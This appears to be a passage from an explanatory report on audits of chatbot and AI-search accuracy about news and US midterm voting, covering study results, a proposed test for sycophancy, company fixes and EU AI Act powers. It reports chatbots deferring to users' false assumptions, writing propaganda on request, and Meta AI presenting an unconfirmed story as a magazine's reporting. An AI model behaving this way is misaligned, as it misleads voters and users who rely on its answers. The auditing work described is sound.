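NPR then looked only at complete failures. A chatbot failed completely if its answer never challenged the false story, and a search engine did if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often, though Google's did much better than Microsoft Bing's.

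The measure favors search engines, because one good link anywhere on the page counts as a success even if nobody clicks on it. That makes the chatbots' lead more convincing. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures included useful context and links. NPR's strict standard did count mixed answers as failures in the main results. In one, Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers as a French magazine's reporting and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not confirm the story.

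### The 2026 test on voting

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It asked them about voting logistics, such as registration deadlines. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes NPR's report on the results. In October, 13.9% of answers were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about which day to vote. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

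Claude gave wrong answers about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The other four tools (Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features) had an average error rate of about 7%, assuming every tool answered the same number of questions. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to any one tool, and a voter's risk of getting a wrong answer depended mainly on which tool they used.

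Anthropic disputed the result for Claude, saying that some of the model's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Programmers use this interface to build Claude into their own products, and it can lack instructions and features that the public chatbot has. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. OpenAI also disputed parts of the findings, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

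Anthropic's objection also applies to much academic work, including the study by Loru and colleagues, who sent their questions through developer interfaces. Researchers prefer these interfaces because a program can use them to ask thousands of questions. To measure how much the interface matters, an auditor could put a random sample of the questions to both the developer interface and the consumer chatbot on the same day and publish the two error rates.

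Audits can produce very different results for the same chatbots when they use different questions. In May 2026 the company Forum AI reported on more than 3,100 questions it put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The 90% is higher because it counts three kinds of failure instead of one. An answer about a candidate's record also contains more facts to get wrong than an answer about a deadline, so the difference between the 36% and the 13.9% is not evidence of a trend.

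### Finding errors without finding their cause

These audits test real products on the live web, which few laboratory experiments do. They show how often users are likely to encounter errors, but seldom why the errors happen. The late deadline that Claude gave for Michigan could have come from an old web page, a page about another election or a misread table. Debiasing methods would not correct any of these problems, since none is a cognitive bias.

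The cause of an error is hard to identify from one answer. In the EBU study, Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and it cited a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news. This could be authority bias, if the broadcaster's name made the segment seem credible. Gemini could also have failed to recognize the satire, or simply followed the question's request for Radio France sources. To find out, an auditor would have to show Gemini the same text attributed to another outlet and ask the question again without that request.

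Auditors could add such comparisons with little extra work. For example, they could ask a chatbot 200 questions about voting deadlines, then ask each one again with the remark "I think it's November 1", using only questions for which that date is wrong. If the chatbot answers 170 correctly without the remark and 140 with it, its error rate rises from 15% to 30%. The 15-point increase is a measure of sycophancy, which an ordinary audit would miss. The auditors should also ask the plain questions twice to see how many answers change by chance, and include some remarks that give the correct date to detect a chatbot that has learned to ignore its users.

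Some existing audits are close to this design. NewsGuard and NPR both ask neutral and leading questions about the same claim, so the difference between the answers measures how far a user's assumption sways the chatbot. *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability*, from Developments Today, reports that NewsGuard found a sharp difference between the two kinds of question in an April 2026 test of Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, on ten false claims about the war in Iran. The malicious prompts are less useful for this purpose, because a chatbot that writes propaganda on request may still identify the claim as false when asked directly.

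The developer guide that the EBU published with its study lists excessive sensitivity to a question's wording, including sycophancy, among the errors to monitor. But the study asked each question in only one wording, so it could not measure this sensitivity.

### Whether companies repair what auditors find

Some evidence suggests that audits lead to changes. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, Bing no longer produced summaries for them. Google said that it updated some of its answers. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that its research on German state elections in 2024 substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. AlgorithmWatch is assessing its own influence here, but the claim is specific to one product and one language.

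Fixing a chatbot's answers to the tested questions may not improve its other answers. Removing the summary for a failed question, for example, prevents that error but may leave similar ones in place. An auditor who reused the same questions in the next round would then record an improvement that most users never experienced. New questions avoid this problem but make the rounds harder to compare, as NewsGuard's figures show. A reasonable compromise is to publish some of the questions and keep the rest secret for the next round, although questions about the news soon go out of date.

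Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after it had written about them, and several models gave misinformation both times. But Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles become part of the training data.

Companies also make improvements without saying that an audit prompted them. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced on October 20 that ChatGPT now drew voting information from Democracy Works, an organization that compiles it with state and local officials. Current official data directly addresses outdated deadlines, which are a problem of missing information, but it would not stop the chatbot from deferring to a user or favoring a claim that many websites repeat.

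### What the EU's AI Act lets regulators examine

Outside auditors usually see only a chatbot's answers, but the European Commission can now examine the model itself. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. It can demand documents from a developer and either evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. It can also require changes, restrict a model's sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

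The Commission may evaluate a model to check whether the developer is following the Act, when the documents don't settle the matter, or to investigate systemic risks. These are risks from the most capable models that could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that made millions of people believe whatever claim appeared most often online might pose such a risk, but treating it as one would be a new use of the law, and the Commission would first need evidence of harm on that scale.

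The Act does not require audits for cognitive bias in models, and no such requirement appears to exist elsewhere. Developers of the most capable models must test them and reduce systemic risks, but the Act does not specify whether those tests must cover authority bias or sycophancy. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, require developers to examine their data for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination. This requirement mainly concerns social prejudice. The Act names one cognitive bias, automation bias, but uses the term for the tendency of people overseeing a system to rely too much on its output.

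Journalists, charities and most academics lack the Commission's powers, but they have run nearly all audits of news answers so far. AlgorithmWatch could study Copilot on a large scale, but barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on other chatbots.
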